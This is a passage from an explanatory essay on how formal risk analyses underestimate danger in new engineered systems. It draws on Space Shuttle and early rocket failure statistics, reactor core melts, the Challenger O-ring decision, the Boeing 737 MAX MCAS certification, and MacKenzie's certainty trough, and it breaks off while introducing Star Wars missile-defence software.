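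To estimate the known risk, Benjamin calculated what the same model would have given if neither accident had happened. Debris strikes and solid rocket motor failures had caused the two accidents, so he replaced their high first-flight figures with the much lower ones from the latest assessment. This lowered the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, a factor of 3.5. Just before the 25th flight, on which NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986, total risk was about 5 times known risk. On that estimate, four-fifths of the danger to *Challenger*'s crew came from risks that a detailed analysis would have missed or underrated. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was about 3.

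In a longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues class the risks behind both accidents as underappreciated, not unknown. Engineers knew before *Challenger* that the O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints could fail in the cold, and before *Columbia* that foam could damage the Shuttle. NASA underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and it had not thoroughly tested its models of the damage. The Shuttle's factor of 5 is therefore better evidence that people underestimate known dangers than that they often meet unforeseen ones.

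The factor also compares hindsight with an analysis that nobody made at the time. The estimates people did make varied much more. In 1982 the firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, who relied more on failure records, put it at about 1 in 35. If the true figure was 1 in 12, Wiggins's estimates were about 80 to 800 times too low, and Weatherwax's was about three times too low. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but Weatherwax's estimate had been fairly close.

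### Early failures of new rockets

Rockets without crews have failed often enough to give better statistics. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 kinds of rocket that first flew in those years. Among the 15 kinds with at least five launches, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches of the 19 kinds.

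Most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the known risk for three early rockets was inferred from their flight records. The steep early fall in failures was attributed to the removal of hidden faults, and the slower trend of later years was extended back to the first launch to estimate the risk that engineers already understood. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a great hurry early in the Cold War, this gives a total risk of 72 percent at the start, about 10 times the known risk of about 7 percent. The American rocket Atlas, developed under less pressure, failed ten times in its first 19 flights, and its total risk at the start was about 3 times its known risk.

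The factor for Delta, another American rocket, was only about 1. Engineers developed Delta from Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. Delta's first launch failed too, but the next four succeeded. Thor's failures had already exposed most of the hidden faults, so Delta's engineers had much less reason to worry about faults they had not foreseen. Sceptics would expect this of a system made from parts with a long record.

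Estimates that cover fewer causes of failure differ more from the actual failure rate. Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, describes how the space industry estimates a rocket's "design reliability". Analysts combine handbook failure rates for thousands of parts, but leave out mistakes in design, manufacture and preparation for launch. They predicted that the basic Titan IV rocket would fail in 2.5 of every 1,000 launches, but it failed in 2 of 39, about 20 times as often. The version with an extra upper stage, called Centaur, failed at nearly nine times the predicted rate. Random failures of parts, the only kind the handbooks cover, caused none of the known American launch failures between 1957 and early 2011.

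Engineers can't easily make up for a poor estimate by flying the rocket a few times. Guarro calculates that if they start with no view of its reliability, they need 114 launches without a failure to be 90 percent confident that it works at least 98 percent of the time. Engineers usually change a rocket's design before it has flown that many times.

For the Shuttle and the three early rockets, Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of loss fell by half about every 40 flights. They fitted curves of the form

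*P*(*n*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−0.018*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of flights so far and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the risk at the start. The risk halves after ln 2/0.018, or about 39, flights and falls to roughly a tenth after 125. They think the rate was similar because each programme had the same policy, which was to remove a fault as soon as a failure revealed it.

The smooth curve fits the Shuttle poorly, because years of flying do not make a system safer if nobody recognises what is dangerous about it. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, since NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. After that, the risk changed in steps. It fell by about 40 percent after the redesign that followed *Challenger*. It then rose by about 80 percent when NASA obeyed a government directive to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more debris hit the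 Shuttle. After *Columbia*, it fell by about 35 percent.

Engineers found some hidden faults before they caused an accident. Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, describes one found in the summer of 1984. If two software modules ran in the same fraction of a second, they altered the delay between the commands to "arm" and to "fire" the mechanism that released the boosters and fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. Engineers first thought the hardware would still work, but a test hours before a planned launch showed that it wouldn't, and NASA postponed the flight to correct the software.

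On *Challenger*'s last flight, the Shuttle's software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. Most were probably harmless. In 1986, analysts found that about 1 in 50 of the errors in software for launch and return could have destroyed the Shuttle. At that rate, 300 errors would include about six dangerous ones.

### Core melts in power reactors

The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of the modern kind. It predicted that American commercial reactors would have one core melt for every 20,000 years of combined operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three accidents in which a core melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident for every 5,000 years of operation, or 4 times the predicted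 rate.

Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. The study had not allowed for the poor instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses at the time did not cover the mistaken actions that set off the Chernobyl disaster. By that count, there was one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction, so the study was nearly right about the risks it covered. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, 10 times the predicted rate, which is why the paper gives a factor of 4 to 10 for the period when the study appeared.

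Three accidents are too few to estimate the factor precisely. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts worldwide by the end of 2012 was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the factor runs from 0.8 to 12. The factor also depends on how accidents are counted. Benjamin and his co-authors count Fukushima as one accident because a single event caused it, but they note that it involved three separate melts. Counting each melt would raise the factor from 4 to nearly 7. The figure of 10 is probably too high, because it comes from a period that ends soon after an accident. The study was about American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

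### Correcting an estimate of 1 in 1,000

An engineer can use these factors without knowing what the hidden hazards are. Suppose an analysis puts the known risk at 1 in 1,000 per mission. The table applies the guidelines in Benjamin and colleagues' longer paper to that risk, restated as multiples of known risk.

| Factor | Kind of project | Basis | Total risk per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now steady | Atlas, Delta and others after 125 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
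| 2 | New system with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | Delta's first 75 flights | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and managers who consult widely | The Shuttle, if it had started with the improvements made after *Columbia* | 1 in 333 |
| 5 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle's first 75 flights | 1 in 200 |
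| Up to 10 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety far behind cost or schedule | Molniya and Soyuz's first 75 flights | 1 in 100 |

Over 20 missions, the chance of at least one loss is about 2 percent with a factor of 1, 10 percent with a factor of 5 and 18 percent with a factor of 10. If the project's managers will accept a risk of up to 1 in 150 per mission, they should approve it with a factor of 1 or 5 and reject it with a factor of 10, even though the analysis is the same in all three cases. The guidelines are cautious in one place, since they base a factor of 2 on Delta, whose measured factor was about 1.

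An engineer can see much of what determines the factor from inside a single team. If she knows only her own part, she may not be able to name any hazards elsewhere, but she can often tell that the deadline is too tight, that nobody has used the technology at this scale before, or that managers do not want to hear bad news.

Multiplying also assumes that hidden risk rises and falls with known risk. One reason to assume this is that engineers who respond to one danger often guard against others as well. After *Columbia*, NASA began to inspect the Shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from meteoroids. But the assumption fails when engineers correct only the exact scenarios on their list. Suppose the total risk is 5 in 1,000, of which 1 in 1,000 is known, and a team halves the known risk. The analysis shows the same improvement however the team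 does this. If the team makes broad improvements that work equally well on hidden faults, the total falls to 2.5 in 1,000. If it makes only narrow repairs, the total falls to 4.5 in 1,000, and the ratio of total to known risk rises from 5 to 9.

### How far to trust the factors

Benjamin's method could not have produced a factor below 1 for the Shuttle. He lowered the figures for the two causes that accidents had revealed and left the others alone, so the known risk had to be smaller than the total. A full test would also count the hazards that analysts had rated too high, which would make the factor smaller. For example, Shuttle analysts once ranked among the top ten risks the chance that four bolts holding down the boosters would stick at launch, until a structural study showed that this was unlikely to destroy the vehicle.

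The retrospective estimates may also be too high. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected 2.5 losses in the Shuttle's first 25 flights. It had one. The chance of one or none at that risk is about 27 percent, so the record does not contradict the estimate. But over all 135 flights, the curve that Benjamin and his co-authors fitted adds up to about 6.5 expected losses, and NASA lost two Shuttles. If the curve were right, the chance of losing two or fewer would be only about 4 percent. This check is rough because the curve smooths over the steps that Hamlin found, and NASA may also have been lucky.

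The choice of rockets could also have exaggerated the problem. The researchers measured the early failure rate by how many launches a rocket took to reach ten failures, and only six of the 19 kinds had failed that often by 1999. They say other methods give noticeably higher or lower early rates. Their wider figures partly answer this worry, because 13 of the 15 kinds with at least five launches had a failure in the first five. But some of the later improvement came from better technology, not from the discovery of hidden faults. Molniya and Soyuz also made over 40 percent of the launches in the long-run average, so that average reflects one family of rockets more than rockets in general.

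These weaknesses make it unwise to rely on 5 as a precise number. They matter less for the weaker claim that the known risk of a new and complicated system usually understates the actual risk, because studies of rockets, reactors and the Shuttle all support that claim using different methods. Sceptics can fairly reply that a large factor does not always mean a large danger. If the known risk is 1 in 10 million, a factor of 5 raises it only to 1 in 2 million.

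### Margins at NASA

NASA routinely adds reserves to its estimates of cost and weight, but in 2014 it had no similar rule for risk. Its limits on the chance of losing a crew were meant to cover the actual risk, according to Dezfuli and colleagues, but NASA had not said how to allow for hazards missing from the analysis. That year the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, warned that the real danger of early flights of the Space Launch System rocket and its Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated figure, and called for "a healthy margin".

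NASA (2014) then published the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, from which Benjamin and his co-authors drew much of their longer paper. Benjamin and his co-authors stress that their factors are not meant as fixed rules for every project. NASA's 2024 training slides include unknown and underappreciated risk in the formula for total risk, but the formula does not give it a size. *Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) described a new safety standard that NASA was still developing. NASA has therefore accepted that unknown and underappreciated risk exists, but there is no clear sign that it requires projects to multiply their estimates by a set factor.

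Everett and Dezfuli have since tried to track how risk falls as a particular rocket gains experience, using SpaceX's Falcon 9 as their example in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson describes a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. She argues that engineers can use it early in development to identify many "unknown unknowns" that previously emerged only once a system was in use. If she is right, projects that use the method should have fewer early failures than Atlas or Soyuz did, and a factor taken from those rockets would be too pessimistic for these projects.

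## Whether people close to the parts notice danger: the Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

Formal analyses miss much of the danger in new systems, but the people who build and test the parts may sense some of it. If they do, an engineer's worry is useful evidence even when she can't put a probability on it. The night before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers warned against launching it. Three decades later, many people at Boeing and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew something about the software that would crash two 737 MAX airliners, but hardly any of them raised an effective alarm.

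### Estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

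NASA eventually lost 2 Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39 percent. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

That comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, on which NASA lost one Shuttle. The expected number of losses was 1.1 under the engineers' estimate and 0.0011 under the managers'. NASA had redesigned the boosters by then, but the managers' estimate is still too low after any plausible adjustment for that. Even the engineers probably underestimated the risk of the earliest flights, which NASA later judged to have been far higher than 1 in 100.

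Louis Ullian, the safety officer at the launch range, had no special knowledge of the Shuttle's parts, but he estimated the risk about as well as the engineers did. He found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk. NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

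For the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers who built the engines thought them 33 times safer than Marshall's engineers did. At least one of these groups was badly wrong, so working closely with the engines did not by itself make an estimate accurate. The outsider was more worried than either group.

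Feynman based his own estimate on past surprises. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Each Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he concluded that the risk from surprises alone was probably no lower than 1 in 500 per mission. Known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

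No main-engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that is 99 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 10,000, 64 percent if it is 1 in 300, and 26 percent if it is 1 in 100. The record therefore can't show which engineers were right, especially since NASA kept improving the engines.

Feynman could also be too easily reassured. He judged the system for checking the Shuttle's flight software to be "of the highest quality", partly because its testers had found unexpected errors only about six times, but the software still contained hundreds of undetected errors.

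Worried experts can also be much too pessimistic. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA study put Apollo's chance of success below 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. Apollo crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and all seven crews came home. If each attempt had had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

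Jones thinks that Apollo's engineers planned cautiously and took great care over details because they were aware of the danger. If he is right, the estimate may have been reasonable when the analysts made it, and turned out wrong partly because of the worry it reflected. Engineers' warnings are therefore hard to judge, because a warning that people act on may look mistaken afterwards.

### The O-rings before *Challenger*

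The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's boosters in Utah and sent them by rail to Florida in segments, which workers stacked and joined. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two O-rings, rubber loops about a quarter of an inch thick, kept the hot gas in. The second ring was a backup for the first.

Thiokol expected ignition pressure to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977, engineers used water to pressurize a motor case to one and a half times the normal pressure and found that the metal bent apart instead, opening a gap just when the rings had to seal it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. In January 1979, he and his superior, John Miller, wrote that the second ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to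 their memos and no sign that Thiokol had received them. Ray also took his data to two O-ring manufacturers and reported their concern that the rings had to do more in this design than they should.

Thiokol's engineers, however, thought the same tests showed that the joint worked, because they had used the same rings for 20 cycles of pressure and only the last few cycles had produced leaks. Successful full-scale firings on the ground then persuaded Marshall's managers too. But according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, engineers had crawled inside the test motors after assembly and packed extra putty into the joints. Nobody did this before a flight, so the joints in the test firings were better protected than the ones that flew.

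In November 1981, on the Shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. The review before the next flight did not mention it. NASA still listed the joint as having a backup, although it acknowledged in the same document that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the joint had no reliable backup, but the Shuttle kept flying with it.

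After a Shuttle flight in January 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an earlier experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius. Officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor". If engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because it has already failed to behave as designed and nobody knows how far the next crack will go. The O-rings' designers had not intended them to erode at all. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but engineers had fitted it to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted. If it predicted erosion to a third of the radius, erosion to two-thirds would not have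 been surprising, even without doubts about the strength of the gas jet.

### The call on the eve of the launch

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from the January 1985 flight, when their rubber sealing rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight so far. Gas had blown past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it over a 110-degree arc. A year later, he and his colleagues learned that *Challenger*'s rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C). Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly, and Boisjoly feared that the rings would not stay pressed against the metal as the joint opened.

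On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that NASA staff asked him several times to quantify his concerns, and that he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that an O-ring had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which made the link between cold and leaks look doubtful.

The engineers' worry was sound, and they had access to better evidence for it than anyone presented, but they had not compared all the earlier flights. The Commission later did so for every flight with data on the rings. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had shown heat damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

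A senior Marshall official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and talked for about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued again for waiting. Then Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

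Lund later told the Commission that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That night, he felt he had to show that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". An engineer with a partial view can rarely prove that a design will fail, but she can often show that it is outside the range anyone has tested, which would have been enough under NASA's usual practice.

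The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument, because a Marshall manager decided not to pass it on. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

Boisjoly and his colleagues were right about which part was in danger and about the cold, but they wrongly expected a leak to make the booster explode at ignition, as specialists had told them it would. When *Challenger* cleared the tower, the engineer Bob Ebeling whispered to Boisjoly that they had "just dodged a bullet". The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

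Boisjoly had also accepted the joint in warmer weather. He told the Commission that tests of the second ring had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". His alarm about the cold was well founded, but heeding it would not have stopped NASA from flying a dangerous joint on warm days.

### How the danger came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she at first thought the *Challenger* disaster was "a typical case of misconduct". She expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure to launch. After years of research, she concluded that what looked like violations had followed NASA's rules. For instance, managers who waived a launch restriction were following a formal procedure for accepting a risk. In her 1996 book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the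 rules*, she writes that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on.

Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Cultures*, explains how people came to accept damage that the design did not allow. Every Shuttle flight had problems, so an unexpected result was not alarming in itself. When engineers first saw erosion, they analysed it and calculated that the joint could tolerate more, which set a precedent. The next flight might show no damage, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Severe cases seemed to come from freak conditions unlikely to recur, and frequent cases came to look like normal operation. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

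The division of knowledge made the danger harder to notice. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers keep information from people who need it, even if nobody means to hide anything. Before each launch, contractors certified their parts to project managers, who reported to the Shuttle programme's managers, who reported to headquarters. In July 1985, Marshall's booster manager placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither the head of the Shuttle programme nor the official above him knew about the restriction. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring trouble in several inches of paperwork for *Challenger*'s last flight.

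Historians still disagree about who was at fault. The Commission blamed managers at Marshall for failing to pass on a hazard they knew about. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall's managers and many of its engineers had studied the joint and sincerely thought it safe, and that investigators judged their decisions in hindsight. That argument has some force, because NASA listed thousands of critical parts, and anyone who looks only at the one that failed will find warnings that seem obvious. But even if every manager was sincere, they were wrong to treat a lack of disasters as evidence that they understood the joint.

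NASA then tried to make it easier for staff to speak up. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by the US government's audit office, found a culture that encouraged people to take safety worries to senior managers. When another joint problem appeared in 1995, NASA dealt with it far more openly than it had with the O-rings. Yet seven years after that report, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged *Columbia*. Foam had been hitting the Shuttle since its first flight, and NASA had budgeted for damaged tiles as a maintenance cost from the design stage. Vaughan found that engineers had written a series of anxious memos about the O-rings, but she found "no worried engineers" in the long history of foam strikes. Open channels had therefore been of little use before *Columbia*'s last flight, because people had no alarm to report. During that flight, some engineers did become alarmed after they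 saw film of the impact, but managers turned down their requests for pictures of the wing.

### How MCAS grew stronger

Boeing's 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted higher and further forward on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise too easily as the aircraft approached a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

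Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft was under strong acceleration, as it would be in such a turn, and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed. Slow flight does not produce strong acceleration, so the engineers removed the acceleration condition. They also let MCAS move the stabiliser further, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

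| | Early design | Version in service |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Sharp turns at high speed | High-speed turns and slow flight near a stall |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and strong acceleration | High angle of attack |
| Largest single movement of the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Each change solved a real problem, but without the acceleration condition, a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, and MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilots used the switches on their control wheels to raise the nose, MCAS waited five seconds and then pushed it down again, as long as the sensor still gave a high reading. The stabiliser could tilt a little less than five degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full movements would take it to its limit if the pilots did not correct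 them.

On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again responded to a false reading, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. In both crashes the software did what its designers had specified, and the accidents came from how it interacted with a faulty sensor and an overloaded crew.

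Boeing's safety analysis had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows a failure with major effects about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single sensor can be acceptable. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, that means ten such failures a year. If 99 percent of crews recover, the fleet would average one crash every ten years, but if only 80 percent recover, it would average two a year. The rating therefore depended heavily on how pilots would respond.

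Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the tests had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with these symptoms at the same time as the moving stabiliser.

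### Who knew what about MCAS

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification of MCAS in 2019. It found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it gave the FAA. Boeing had described the software to the FAA in fragments, to groups that had little contact with one another. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known.

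In March 2016, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it would act only far outside normal flight. That November he learned by accident that it now worked at low speed too. He wrote to a colleague that it was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Although he had worked closely with the aircraft, he had spent months confidently describing a version of MCAS that no longer existed. His ignorance doesn't fully explain the omission, though, because Boeing still left MCAS out of the manual after he found out.

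The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described several other warnings in its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". In 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer was right to ask, but Boeing's analysis treated one sensor as sufficient because of the "major" rating, which rested on the assumption about pilots. Anyone who had considered the engineer's question together with the test pilot's result would have had good reason to question that rating.

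A third warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, who knew nothing about MCAS. In June 2018, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were making mistakes and that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Boeing to stop the production line. Investigators did not attribute either crash to the factory, so Pierson had warned of a different hazard from the one that killed people. His warning was still some evidence about the company, because a firm that rushes its factory staff may also be rushing its engineers.

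The committee thought people were to blame for some of the ignorance. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function outside the company, because doing so might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent reported undue pressure. Some people may have seen danger but stayed quiet because they feared the consequences of speaking up.

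The first crash exposed the danger, though some people saw it more clearly than others. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told airlines to remind pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the FAA made its estimate.

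### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system, including software like MCAS, that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and about how it can fail. Congress also directed the FAA to require a safety assessment for each significant design change. The assessment must cover effects on the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, and account for later changes. Under that requirement, someone would have had to reconsider MCAS as a whole when Boeing strengthened it in 2016.

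The act also protects people's freedom to speak. It bars manufacturers from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA, requires the FAA to approve their appointments, and gives whistleblowers at manufacturers legal protection. The FAA can still delegate work to companies, but when a critical feature is new or unusual, it must first check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots.

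The act makes it more likely that somebody will have all the relevant information, but it can't guarantee that they will see how it fits together. The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. That month, Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

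### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology tend to be those who are committed to it but do not produce the knowledge about it. He thinks people oversimplify when they expect those closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know little about it to fear it. His argument draws partly on research for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many debatable assumptions lay behind them. Officials who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the figures were much surer of the figures. The strongest doubters were outsiders, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, who argued that nobody had tested the missiles over the route they would fly in a war. On a graph of uncertainty against distance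 from the work, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips among the committed users to form the certainty trough, and rises to its highest point among the outsiders.

The Shuttle estimates partly match this pattern. NASA's managers were the most confident about the engines, and the independent consultant was the least. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the engines, were far more confident than Marshall's. The estimates fit the pattern better if we count Marshall's engineers as the makers rather than Rocketdyne's.

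MacKenzie's curve is a sketch, so it has no units and doesn't show how much surer one group should be than another. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a deeper objection in a 2005 study of climate models. Teams in several places build parts of these models, and many people both build and use them, so she found it hard to say who counted as a maker. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's faults. The trough describes how sure people are, so it doesn't necessarily show who is most mistaken.

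Lahsen's point about makers and users matters for large engineering projects because each engineer makes her own part but uses everyone else's. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, she sees the doubtful assumptions in her own work and takes her colleagues' results at face value. If everyone does this, nobody doubts the combination, even though each part has somebody who doubts it. MCAS looks like a case of this. Its designers relied on an assumption about pilots, and the people who wrote the pilots' manual relied on an outdated description of MCAS.

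### Partial views that people don't notice

Thiokol's engineers and Forkner all had partial views, but the Thiokol engineers could say where theirs ended. They had flown rings at 53°F but not at 29°F, and Lund said that "we just don't know how much further we can go" below the old limit. In the spring of 2016, Forkner did not think of his knowledge of MCAS as incomplete, so it gave him no reason to worry or to ask. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was in a better position, because he knew there was something he needed to find out.

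This affects how much anyone should read into a team's worry or its silence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a system contains a dangerous hidden fault. One team knows the limits of its knowledge and has asked its neighbours about the gaps. It would raise an alarm in 60 percent of cases where the fault exists and in 20 percent of cases where it doesn't. If this team raises an alarm, the chance of a fault goes up to

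(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percent. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. Now suppose that another team doesn't know that a neighbouring part has changed, and raises an alarm 5 percent of the time whether or not the fault exists. Its silence leaves the chance at exactly 1 percent. A manager who hears no complaints from either team needs to find out which kind of silence she is hearing, for example by asking each team what it assumes about its neighbours' parts and when it last checked.

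## Whether testing and proof can replace an overall view: missile-defence software

A project may have nobody who understands the whole system, even if every team knows the limits of its knowledge and asks the right questions. Engineers trust many such systems anyway, because they have tested them thoroughly or watched them work for years. In 1985, American computer scientists argued about missile-defence software that nobody could test in realistic conditions and that had to work the first time.

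### Parnas's resignation

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people called Star Wars. Its planners imagined a network of satellites and ground stations that would detect a Soviet attack, track the missiles and shoot them down. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the programme's computing advisers, a missile fires its engines for only a few minutes, then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit the warheads, as they fall through the atmosphere, may be as short as 40 seconds. With so little time, computers would have to run most of the battle.

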